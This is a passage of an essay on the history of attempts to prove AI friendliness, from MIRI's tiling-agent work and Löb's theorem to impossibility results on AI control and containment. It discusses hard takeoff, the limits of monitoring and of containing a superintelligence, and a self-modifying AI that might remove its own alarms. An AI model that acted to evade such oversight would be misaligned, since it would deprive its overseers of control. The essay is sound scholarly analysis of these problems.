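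The theorem also sets a very high standard for power. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. For the 300th digit, that allows about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than any real computer could carry out. The sequences that require complex predictors take even longer to generate, and Legg called them practically impossible to compute. An AI wouldn't have to predict such sequences to cure diseases or take control of the world.

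Engineers can't use the short predictor because it is impossibly slow. Legg thought that a more realistic theory would have to restrict both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, which would make the mathematics much harder. He also wrote that powerful predictors must still be complex under measures that take computing time into account. His work is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a simple master algorithm with a proof of its abilities, but it doesn't establish the prior-knowledge claim about friendliness.

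### The complexity of the world

Goertzel also published a paper in 2006 whose title gives its thesis, that the world's complexity appears to limit AI friendliness and similar ideas (listed in Sotala and Yampolskiy, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, 2015). He and Joel Pitt made the case again in 2012. They thought that a proof of friendliness would probably require both dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of a goal that moral philosophers had long failed to specify.

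Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly without assuming anything about its surroundings. A proof that depends on the surroundings needs a formal description of them, but the physical world is extremely complex, and physicists don't yet have a complete and consistent theory of it.

An engineer can prove from a greenhouse robot's program that it will open the water valve whenever the soil sensor reads below 20%, without using any theory of plants. To prove that the tomatoes will survive, the engineer needs such a theory, along with facts about diseases, the weather and the pipe that supplies the water. If the engineer leaves out a fungus, the tomatoes may still die even though every step of the proof is valid.

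In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore argued more broadly that mathematicians have only ever been able to solve a "pitiably small corner" of all possible systems. He wrote that many people believe the rest are impossible to solve, not just difficult. Yudkowsky's reply to Rice's theorem partly answers this, since engineers can look for a design in the small corner they understand. But they can choose only the AI, not the world it operates in, so the reply is much weaker against Goertzel's argument than against Rice's theorem.

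Engineers can build bridges without a complete theory of physics because they use approximations that have worked before. Such approximations are less helpful for a superintelligent AI, because people would want it partly to do things that nobody had done before, and the approximations would have no record of success there.

The world may also contain other AIs. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard turned prediction into a game between intelligent agents. Using a result similar to Legg's, he showed that agents with enormous computing resources end up in an arms race for more, and he found experimental evidence that the same is true of agents with more modest resources. A proof that one AI is friendly would not show that it could compete with a rival that has more computing resources.

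Goertzel and Pitt concluded that a provably friendly AI, or one with any other kind of guarantee, "is not achievable", though they said they would love to be wrong. They were less pessimistic than the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who in 2005 had put the odds of a vastly superhuman mind caring about human benefit at close to zero. Goertzel and Pitt thought people could still make a friendly outcome significantly more likely than not. Their suggestions included teaching an AI ethics in stages, as people teach children, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with many people involved.

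### What the Singularity Institute thought it could guarantee

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had publicly accepted that nobody can guarantee the final result of an agent's dealings with its environment. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) acknowledged this but thought people might be able to guarantee "what the agent is trying to do, given its knowledge."

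They used Deep Blue as an example. An engineer who inspects its program can't establish that it will beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, but might establish that it searches for positions in which it wins and not ones in which it loses.

Yudkowsky and colleagues expected strong guarantees about an AI's motives to be possible because a computer chip is an almost perfectly predictable environment, so an engineer can reason about a program without modeling the outside world. They hoped the guarantees would also cover how an AI rewrites itself, which they considered especially important. If a plan fails in the outside world, the AI can correct its beliefs and try another plan. But it may need to make a million changes to its own code, one after another, without a single catastrophic mistake. For a 99% chance of success, assuming the changes are independent, the risk from each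 change must be no more than about one in 100 million. No practical amount of trial and error could establish a risk that low, which is why a proof would be so valuable.

This position is consistent with Legg's theorem, which limits what people can prove about how well an agent predicts the world. The Institute hoped to prove what the agent would do with its predictions. As with the chess program and its engine, the proof would hold whether the predictions were good or bad.

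### A well-meaning AI with a false belief

Suppose that an AI runs the water supply for a town of 20,000 people and tries to keep as many of them healthy as possible. It detects bacteria in the water and expects 40 people to fall ill if it does nothing. It could add chlorine from a storage tank. Unfortunately, a supplier has filled the tank with weedkiller, which would make everyone ill. The AI is 99.99% sure that the tank contains chlorine, so if it adds the contents at once, the number of people it expects to fall ill is

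0.0001 × 20,000 = 2.

It could also test the tank first. That would take an hour, during which it expects one more person to fall ill from the bacteria. One is fewer than two, so the AI runs the test and discovers the weedkiller.

If the AI were 99.999% sure instead, it would expect only 0.2 illnesses from adding the contents immediately, so it would skip the test and poison the town. In both versions the AI chooses the action it expects to harm the fewest people, so a proof that it always does so would be correct. The proof guarantees some caution, because a well-meaning AI will check its beliefs when checking seems worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI's confidence is justified. If suppliers fill one tank in a thousand with the wrong chemical, the AI in the second version was far too confident.

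The value of a proof about motives also depends on choosing the right motives. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. A proof that its goals would never change would have made matters worse. They suggested that an AI might instead learn what people value by observing them and asking questions. The engineer would then have to prove a more complicated statement, which must define what counts as learning correctly.

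Even a careful attempt to write that statement could go wrong. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who feared that someone would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of "safety", which he wrote happens a lot in cryptography. Michael Wilson, who directed research at Bitphase AI, thought provable friendliness was better than probabilistic methods if it was available, but he also wanted "many layers of redundancy".

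### How much of the original aim was left

The Institute's 2010 paper described Friendly AI as AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". In 2001 Yudkowsky had defined it as AI whose actions benefit people rather than harm them. The AI that poisons the town could meet the 2010 description but not the 2001 definition. The later aim would therefore not satisfy someone who wanted a promise that a superintelligence would do no harm.

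But Yudkowsky had never made that promise. His 2001 book had offered only a comparison of risks. In 2010 the Institute was more ambitious in one respect, because it hoped for strong guarantees about motives.

Such a guarantee would be very useful if it covered the right motives. When people in the town started to fall ill, a well-meaning AI would shut off the water, call for doctors and check its other tanks. An AI that cared only about keeping the pipes free of bacteria might carry on. Most human institutions rely on the same kind of protection, since doctors and pilots also act on false beliefs and usually try to correct their mistakes when they discover them.

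This protection works only while people can recover from the mistake. A more intelligent AI would probably have fewer false beliefs, but it could also act on a much larger scale. If it released a gas to cool the planet and was wrong about how the gas affected crops, it might come to understand its error but be unable to undo it before people starved.

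## 2010 to 2016: whether to demand proof, and the attempt to supply it

The Singularity Institute hoped to prove that an AI's motives would stay the same while it rewrote itself, but in 2010 nobody had done so. People who wanted to build advanced AI had to decide whether to wait for a proof. Goertzel argued against waiting in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published on 29 October 2010. He was an adviser to the Institute and had held the title of Director of Research there, and it had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AI project. When he wrote about his AI work on his blog, commenters told him that building an AI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone.

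### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that anyone who develops advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for this belief, so he put one together from four claims he had often heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
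2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

He agreed that the conclusion followed from these premises, and he found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. But the size of mind design space only shows what to expect if a mind is picked at random, and nobody proposes to build an AI that way. Designers would aim to match human values. The argument therefore needs the premise that human values are fragile, so that an AI that narrowly missed them would be as disastrous as one picked at random.

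Goertzel doubted that premise. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all those changes took place among humans, who share a brain design, and there is no historical example of human values in another kind of mind.

He thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't estimate its probability. He considered it very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He also complained that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. Suppose that somebody gives a hard takeoff a 50% chance, and gives disaster a 50% chance if one happens. The probability of disaster by this route is

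0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

That is a frightening figure, but it isn't "highly likely". To reach 90%, both probabilities would have to be about 95%.

Goertzel was also unsure what "provably" meant. He suggested that a provably safe AI might be one whose safety follows from mathematical arguments and assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. Those assumptions would include the laws of physics, so a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revised those laws.

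His other doubt was closer to the prior-knowledge claim. He strongly suspected that any AI with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would be unpredictable to some degree. He based this on neuroscience and his own design work, and did not claim to have proved it. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might lead to a provably safe AI, but it would have needed far too much computing power to build. Even if he was right, designers could know the limits on an AI's choices without being able to predict each choice.

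### Testing and the single misstep

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study how they behaved in order to develop a theory of AI ethics. Humanity would then decide whether to build something more powerful. He also thought delay would do harm, since many people die each day and an advanced AI could help cure diseases. He acknowledged that his plan would look reckless to anyone who accepted the Scary Idea, because an early system might improve itself and destroy everyone before the researchers had their theory.

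The two sides shared many assumptions. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) by listing points of agreement, including that humans were on a risky course in general. The two sides disagreed about how much people could safely learn by trial and error.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky explained why he distrusted testing. He and Muehlhauser were discussing the strategy of the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, with three people who had doubts about it: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript from MIRI (2013), Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted such guarantees for exactly what they covered. If 1,000 items drawn from a well-mixed barrel were all good,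 he would trust that the next one had less than a one in 1,000 chance of being bad.

Even this was slightly generous, because a barrel with one bad item in 1,000 would pass the same test 37% of the time.

Yudkowsky's main worry was that an AI might later face conditions unlike those in its tests. A policy that works 10,000 times in simulation could still fail in the real world, where conditions differ. An AI that becomes superintelligent will also be able to change things that it could never change during its tests. He regarded each rewrite of its own code as a possible "critical failure", because a mistake could permanently alter what the AI was trying to do. He did not believe that testing could justify even 90% confidence in a superintelligence.

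Steinhardt objected that the human brain has no small core that makes its decisions, and that it keeps working when a surgeon removes a part, unlike a program that one bad line can ruin. Yudkowsky answered that people hardly modify themselves, and that brains often go wrong anyway. Both points have some force, since a mind with many overlapping parts may survive errors that would wreck a simpler one, but evolution never tested how well brains edit themselves.

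Muehlhauser compared MIRI's approach with sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case of damage. He thought a superintelligence would need much more work of the same kind. Steinhardt thought the comparison made proof look more useful than it is, because a Mars rover operates in an unusually simple environment.

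Amodei asked about a vision system that had learned to recognise objects in a way nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put one into a Friendly AI if people understood the learning algorithm and the system supplied only beliefs, not decisions. He wanted the greatest rigour in the parts that control the AI's choices and its changes to itself. He was therefore demanding less proof than Goertzel had supposed, although designers would have to be able to keep those parts separate.

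### Fox and Sotala's objections

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala accepted that advanced AI was dangerous but doubted that MIRI's plan would make it safer. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), they argued that while MIRI looked for a perfect theory, a team willing to combine whatever imperfect techniques worked would probably finish first. They added that a safe design would be of little use if somebody else had already built a dangerous AI.

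They also argued that a proof about a design wouldn't cover the machine engineers built. AIXI is a precise mathematical definition, but researchers had to scale it down to toy systems to make it work. A Friendly AI would need similar compromises, and each one could introduce an error. The proof itself might also contain a mistake. The AI would therefore need the same imperfect safety measures as rival designs, such as ways to confine it or to detect bad behaviour.

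Fox and Sotala illustrated their preference with some numbers. One strategy has a 10% chance of producing a completely safe AI. Another has a 40% chance of producing an AI that is 40% likely to be safe. The chances of a good result are

0.10 × 1.00 = 10% and 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%,

so the less perfect strategy is better. They did not want MIRI to abandon its theory, and thought people could work on both approaches at once.

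Yudkowsky replied that an idea that sounds 40% likely to work may have no chance at all, because small risks add up over many rewrites. If an AI changes itself a billion times, and each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the goals will almost certainly be corrupted. He argued that people who were content with 40% would never study a design closely enough to discover this.

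In Fox and Sotala's example, the imperfect strategy remains better as long as its AI has more than a 25% chance of being safe. The disagreement is therefore about whether Yudkowsky's reasoning, which assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, describes real AIs. If the AI kept a copy of its old code and could recognise and reverse a bad change, many small risks would not add up to certain failure. But a bad change might damage the part of the AI that recognises bad changes.

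Others in the discussion suggested several layers of protection, so that a mistake in one would not be fatal. One participant proposed alarms that would go off if the AI did something its designers had ruled out. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a last resort. He thought they might warn people in time to abandon a design, but that fixing the immediate problem and carrying on would be suicidal. He also pointed out that an AI able to rewrite itself would need some reason to leave the alarm in place.

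None of this answers the objection about implementation. Engineers can sometimes prove things about a finished program or circuit as well as its design, as chip makers do, but this gets harder with every shortcut they take to make the system run. A cryptography researcher who joined the discussion on Yudkowsky's side said that a student had tried to implement a security theorem published in a major peer-reviewed journal and found that the theorem was false, which supports Fox and Sotala on this point.

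### What the proof was supposed to cover

One reader of Goertzel's essay thought Goertzel had misunderstood who was supposed to do the proving. In this reader's view, the designers would try to understand human values well enough to give the AI a good goal, rather than prove that the AI was harmless. The AI would then prove to itself that each change to its code preserved that goal.

Yudkowsky described the purpose of proof in much the same way in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), his June announcement of a new paper. He wrote that using proof was "not about achieving some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". He argued that an AI can rely on a billion valid proofs from true axioms without becoming more likely to err, whereas a small risk in every test adds up. A person copied into a computer would have the same problem, since even very careful human judgement is unlikely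 to be right a billion times in a row.

This version of the aim avoids several of Goertzel's objections, because the AI doesn't need to prove anything about the weather, aliens or the future of physics. It still needs to prove that its next version will pursue the same goal. The obvious method is to let the AI make a change only when it has proved the change safe. MIRI's researchers started with this method and found that a theorem from the 1950s was an obstacle to it.

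### Löb's theorem

People generally assume that whatever they can prove is true. A mathematician who trusts a set of axioms will say, "If these axioms prove that a number is prime, then it is prime." But a formal system can rarely prove such a statement about itself.

Let T be a formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". T can express this statement because logicians can represent proofs as numbers. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

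if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. For example, T can't prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" unless T proves that 2 + 2 = 5.

The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, which is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Make a new system, S, by adding "φ is false" to T as an axiom.
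2. S proves that φ is false, so it also proves that T doesn't prove φ.
3. If S contained a contradiction, T could prove φ by showing that its falsehood leads to that contradiction. By proving that T doesn't prove φ, S has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, S must be inconsistent. T therefore proves φ.

A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so the difficulty is not confined to imaginary computers with unlimited power.

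### An AI that cannot approve its own copy

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam above a town. It carries out a plan b only if it can prove, in T, the statement Safe(b), which says that b will never flood the town. The AI is considering whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

The AI can read the successor's code, so it can prove that for every plan b,

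(the successor carries out b) → □Safe(b).

But it needs to prove that

(the successor carries out b) → Safe(b).

To get from "T proves that plan b is safe" to "b is safe", the agent needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every plan b its successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for plans that it proves safe. If T proved it for all plans, T would prove that every plan was safe, including one that opened all the gates during a storm.

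If the AI checked each of the successor's plans in advance, the successor could never use a plan that the first AI had not already worked out, and there would be little point in building it. MIRI's researchers used the name *Vingean reflection* for the problem of trusting a more intelligent successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The name refers to Vinge, who had written about the difficulty of predicting minds more intelligent than one's own.

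The AI would refuse even an exact copy of itself for the same reason, so its refusal does not depend on finding a fault in the successor. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. They called the behaviour they wanted *tiling*, in which each agent approves a similar agent with the same goals, like a pattern repeating across a floor.

### Five levels of trust

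The designers could add the missing assumption as a new axiom. Call the original system T₀, and build a stronger system T₁ that contains T₀ together with "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. It can't approve one that uses T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well. The designers can repeat the process:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ together with "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ", for every φ.

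Suppose they start at T₅:

| AI | System it uses | Successors it can still have after it |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | T₅ | 5 |
| First successor | T₄ | 4 |
| Second successor | T₃ | 3 |
| Third successor | T₂ | 2 |
| Fourth successor | T₁ | 1 |
| Fifth successor | T₀ | 0 |

Each AI can prove less than the one before it. Five levels of trust therefore last five generations, and the fifth successor can't approve another AI that acts on its own proofs.

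Combining all the levels into one infinite system doesn't solve the problem. An AI that used such a system could approve a successor at any level, but it would have to pick one. If it picked level one trillion, each later successor would still have to use a lower level than the one before it.

A trillion generations might be enough in practice. A more serious difficulty is that this method requires each AI to use a weaker logic than the last, although the designers wanted each one to reason better. The method also prevents an AI from ever trusting an equal. People can trust one another's mathematics without first ranking themselves, which suggests that the method is a poor model of sensible reasoning.

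### Ways round the obstacle

In *Tiling Agents*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that there were technical ways to avoid the obstacle. They had refined their work at MIRI workshops with other mathematicians, including Paul Christiano. One technique, called parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed level with an unspecified whole number, κ (the Greek letter kappa). The system T now includes the following rule for every statement φ about κ:

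if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose that the dam AI must prove that the town will stay dry for the next κ days. It checks for itself that the town will be dry today. Tomorrow its successor will take over, and the successor will act only if T proves that the town will then stay dry for κ days. The rule lets the first AI conclude that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days after today. Together with today, that makes

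1 + (κ − 1) = κ

days, so it can approve the successor. The successor can use the same system and the same reasoning to approve the next AI, and the levels never run out. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the rule never goes from "T proves φ(κ)" to φ(κ) itself. As κ can be any number, the proof covers every day in the future.

Some other methods of keeping the levels from running out caused a new problem. Suppose the AI has to open a drainage gate once, on any day it likes. It proves that its successor will ensure the gate is opened, so it leaves the job to that successor. The successor reasons the same way, and the gate stays shut forever. Researchers called this the *procrastination paradox*. With parametric polymorphism, the AI would have to prove that the gate will open within κ days. It can't prove this by always leaving the job until tomorrow, because κ might be 1.

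Another solution, the *consistency waterfall*, is an endless series of systems, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. That is enough for an AI that must never flood the town. If a plan would cause a flood on day 90, a calculation of the first 90 days would prove it, so a consistent system couldn't also prove that the plan was safe. But consistency alone doesn't show that a promised event will ever happen, so the AI can't use it to justify postponing opening the gate.

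*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post on these methods, concludes that researchers could solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were still dissatisfied. One remaining concern was whether an AI could trust itself as an ordinary part of the world. Suppose it finds a note in its memory saying that it proved a theorem last week, but the note doesn't include the proof. A person would probably rely on the note. An AI that uses T would again need to infer φ from "T proves φ", so it would have to find the proof a second time.

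A more serious limitation was that these agents reasoned with certainty. Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The paper included a version for environments that the agent only partly understood, but its extension to probabilities was crude, and it left open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should make decisions.

Probabilistic arguments are harder to check than proofs because new information can overturn their conclusions. A valid proof stays valid whatever else is learned, so an AI can accept one from a source it doesn't trust, as long as it checks every step. Checking each statement in a probabilistic argument is not enough, because a dishonest adviser can make a flood seem unlikely without saying anything false, by mentioning only the dry years on record.

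Limited computing power raised a similar difficulty. An AI can't insist on the best possible successor, because it can't compare them all. If it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may settle for a poor one when it could easily have found a better one. The paper did not solve this problem either.

One critic asked why anyone should expect this model to resemble a future AI. He suggested that there might be ten billion equally plausible models, so work on any one of them was unlikely to be useful. He thought MIRI could reduce the risk more by getting capable, public-spirited people into positions of influence. Yudkowsky had already defended the approach when he announced the paper, by comparing it to chess. He argued that a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power is very different from Deep Blue, but that someone who can't even describe the unlimited program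 doesn't understand the problem. He told the critic that a precise model was useful because it let people identify exactly what it couldn't do, and that AIXI had helped him in this way. This is a good defence of the paper as a first step, but it doesn't show that later steps would lead to a working AI.

In January 2015 MIRI released a report on Vingean reflection by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They thought it unlikely that real AIs would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The same year Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied one of the techniques in HOL, a system that engineers and mathematicians use to check proofs by computer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers their paper. An outside reviewer found it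 hard to predict how far such methods could go in practice.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An AI that can't prove everything needs a way to estimate how likely an unproved statement is to be true. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one. If a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The rules of probability therefore require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the claim, even if they haven't had time to calculate the digit.

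Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, described an algorithm that lets a reasoner assign probabilities to statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. They compared the reasoner's beliefs to prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. As the reasoner sees more proofs, it adjusts its prices.

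Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 60 cents and its opposite also at 60 cents. A trader could sell it one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two will turn out to be true, so the trader will pay out $1 and keep 20 cents whatever happens. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner for which no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses can exploit its prices to make unlimited profits over time.

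Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that many kinds of good reasoning follow from meeting it. They call such an algorithm a logical inductor. If nobody can find a quick way to predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. If a program only produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns this long before it could have run the program on every input.

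A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. For this, its present probability must do more than match the average it expects to hold later. Suppose that a reasoner thinks a statement is 50% likely, and expects its future self to settle on either 90% or 10% with equal chances. The average is still 50%. But if the reasoner also believes that the statement will be true exactly when its future self says 10%, it plainly doesn't trust its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes a stronger condition that rules this out. Roughly,

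P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

If the reasoner learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it should now consider the statement at least about 90% likely. This condition holds only approximately, and the reasoner can access its future beliefs only to a limited precision. These limits help it avoid the paradoxes that arise when a system makes exact claims about itself.

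The result showed that a reasoner can have well-founded trust in its own future thinking without proving that its future conclusions will be true. But Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses computing power very inefficiently. It also forms beliefs without making decisions, so it has no goals for a successor to preserve. The guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that might be, and an AI that rewrites itself may not survive the errors it makes before then.

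Progress on agents that make decisions was slow. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched some basic results on goal preservation for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

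### From Friendly AI to AI alignment

MIRI changed its name for these problems while working on them. The 2013 tiling paper belonged to a series called "Open Problems in Friendly AI", and in April 2014 a post on the forum LessWrong still advertised a "Southern California FAI Workshop". But on 15 January 2015, the summary of Fallenstein and Soares's report in MIRI's *New report* (2015) stressed the need to ensure that the result of an intelligence explosion "is aligned with human interests".

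Soares and Fallenstein first titled MIRI's research agenda from this period *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. "AI alignment" gradually became the usual name for the field, and "Friendly AI" came to refer mainly to Yudkowsky's earlier project.

The new name, "alignment", suited a wider range of machines than "Friendly AI", which had usually meant a superintelligence designed to be good from the start. Researchers could ask how well even a modest system was aligned with what its users wanted. Taylor et al. (2016) asked how to build machine-learning systems that would find a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. A system might, for example, plan to fill the world with robotic laboratories that ran experiments efficiently but badly damaged the living environment.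 People would object to that plan if they saw it, but nobody knew how to define "drastic" precisely enough for a machine to avoid such plans.

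## 2016 to 2026: theorems on the limits of AI safety

While MIRI looked for proofs that an AI would keep its goals, other researchers tried to prove that nobody could make a powerful AI safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the most direct attempt in his 2020 paper on controllability. He complained that nobody had shown the problem to be solvable, and he quoted Yudkowsky's 2006 answer at length. He looked for a strict mathematical impossibility and concluded that people can build "Safer AI" but never a 100% safe one.

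### Yampolskiy's proof and his arguments

Yampolskiy asked how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Yudkowsky's question was different, because a Friendly AI acts for people's good whether or not they control it. A proof that people can't stay in control therefore wouldn't settle whether a Friendly AI can exist. Yampolskiy himself wrote that losing control to an AI doesn't necessarily threaten human survival.

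Yampolskiy studied the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, because a solution for that case would also cover easier ones. Proving that nobody can control such a system wouldn't rule out controlling a weaker AI or one that can't rewrite itself. He accepted that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he left the cases in between for later work.

He distinguished four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

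- Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

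Yampolskiy claimed to prove that none of these can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. For explicit control, he imagined giving the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys the order, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required:

the AI obeys the order if and only if it does not obey the order.

This is a valid proof that no agent can obey every order. But it has nothing to do with intelligence or harm, and it applies equally to a soldier or a waiter. A car that rejected an order as nonsensical and drove on carefully would break the rule of perfect obedience without endangering anyone.

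He argued against delegated control but did not offer a proof. His example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together. The AI would serve this extrapolated humanity, whose values might be very different from ours and might even favour an end to human reproduction. He concluded that as long as a superintelligence's values differ from people's, people are neither in control nor safe.

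People who hand over every decision are not in control, but they aren't always unsafe when the decision-maker's values differ from theirs. A doctor may care more about a patient's health than the patient does, and the patient may live longer as a result. Yampolskiy showed that extrapolated values could be terrible, but not that they must be. Yudkowsky had feared the same possibility when he considered a Last Judge.

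Yampolskiy treated implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes. He drew a graph on which control falls and autonomy rises as an AI becomes more capable, but he didn't derive the curves from axioms or data. He also thought an AI at a suitable point on the graph could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

He then listed impossibility theorems from other fields and argued that a solution to the control problem would contradict them. This argument works only if solving the control problem requires doing what a theorem forbids. Designers of a friendly AI don't need to classify all possible programs, for example, so they don't need to contradict Rice's theorem.

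One of the proofs he quoted, by another writer, concludes that nobody can keep every advanced AI under control. In its scenario, engineers have proved an advanced AI safe, but somebody extracts its code, removes the safety features and distributes the result. This is a reasonable warning about what people might do, but the proof assumes that a provably safe AI is possible.

Yampolskiy also quoted Yudkowsky, who said that a proof against stable goals would have to establish one of two things. The first is that nobody can know that an AI's goals will survive many rounds of self-modification with a low total risk of failure. The second is that nobody can reliably tie those goals to the results the programmers chose, as the AI represents them. The "Disobey!" paradox does not establish either of these.

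### No general test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no test can correctly decide in advance, for every program and every input, whether an AI would hurt anyone. Their proof works like the one about the gardening robot. It uses a program that runs another program in isolation and harms people if and only if that other program stops, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. The result supports the general-test claim.

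Alfonseca and colleagues also concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They assumed that it could simulate any program, that its input could be arbitrarily complex and that it could take at least one harmful action. This conclusion covers a single machine and all its possible inputs, so it would go beyond a limit on classifying programs.

The argument is correct for a machine that carries out any program it receives, including instructions to hurt people. But a machine that can simulate a harmful program does not have to carry it out. An engineer's laptop can simulate opening a dam's gates while the real gates stay shut. If an AI never takes the harmful action, whatever its input, a test that always answers "harmless" is always right about that AI. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming that the AI will do what it is able to do, an assumption Yudkowsky illustrated with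 giant cheesecakes.

Alfonseca and colleagues also set a demanding standard for containment. A strategy must block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A filter that sometimes blocks harmless actions fails this standard, although it may keep everyone safe.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proved a similar result for agents that act repeatedly. His agent chooses each action from the history of everything it has observed and done. A set of rules divides all possible histories into good and bad. The rules must forbid something and always leave the agent a good action. Jilk used these conditions to construct one policy that always follows the rules and another that breaks them, then applied Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every policy, whether it always follows the rules.

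The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the one he stated. Jilk required that

for every next observation, some action is good.

But his good policy needs an action that works in every case:

some action is good for every next observation.

The theorem fails for a rule such as taking an umbrella on exactly those days when it later rains. There is a right choice whether or not it rains, but nobody can be sure in the morning which it is. No policy is therefore guaranteed to follow the rule, so a test that labels every policy "bad" is always correct. The proof works if what the agent observes afterwards never affects whether an action was good. Jilk defined this condition but left it out of the theorem.

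The umbrella rule also shows how much the existence claim depends on the definition of friendliness. If a friendly agent must always produce good results in a world it can't predict, then perhaps no agent is friendly, not even the kindest human. The existence claim would then be true, but only because the definition requires foresight as well as benevolence.

### Predicting consequences

Jilk's theorem is only about rules for actions, but he thought people cared more about consequences. To guarantee good consequences, engineers would have to work backwards from the results they want to the actions that would produce them. That requires a model of the world, as Goertzel had also argued, and even the known laws of physics allow only limited prediction of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly. If an error of one millimetre doubled every day, after 30 days it would be

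2^30 millimetres ≈ 1,074 kilometres.

An AI would also affect people, and scientists' models of minds and societies are much less successful than their models of physics.

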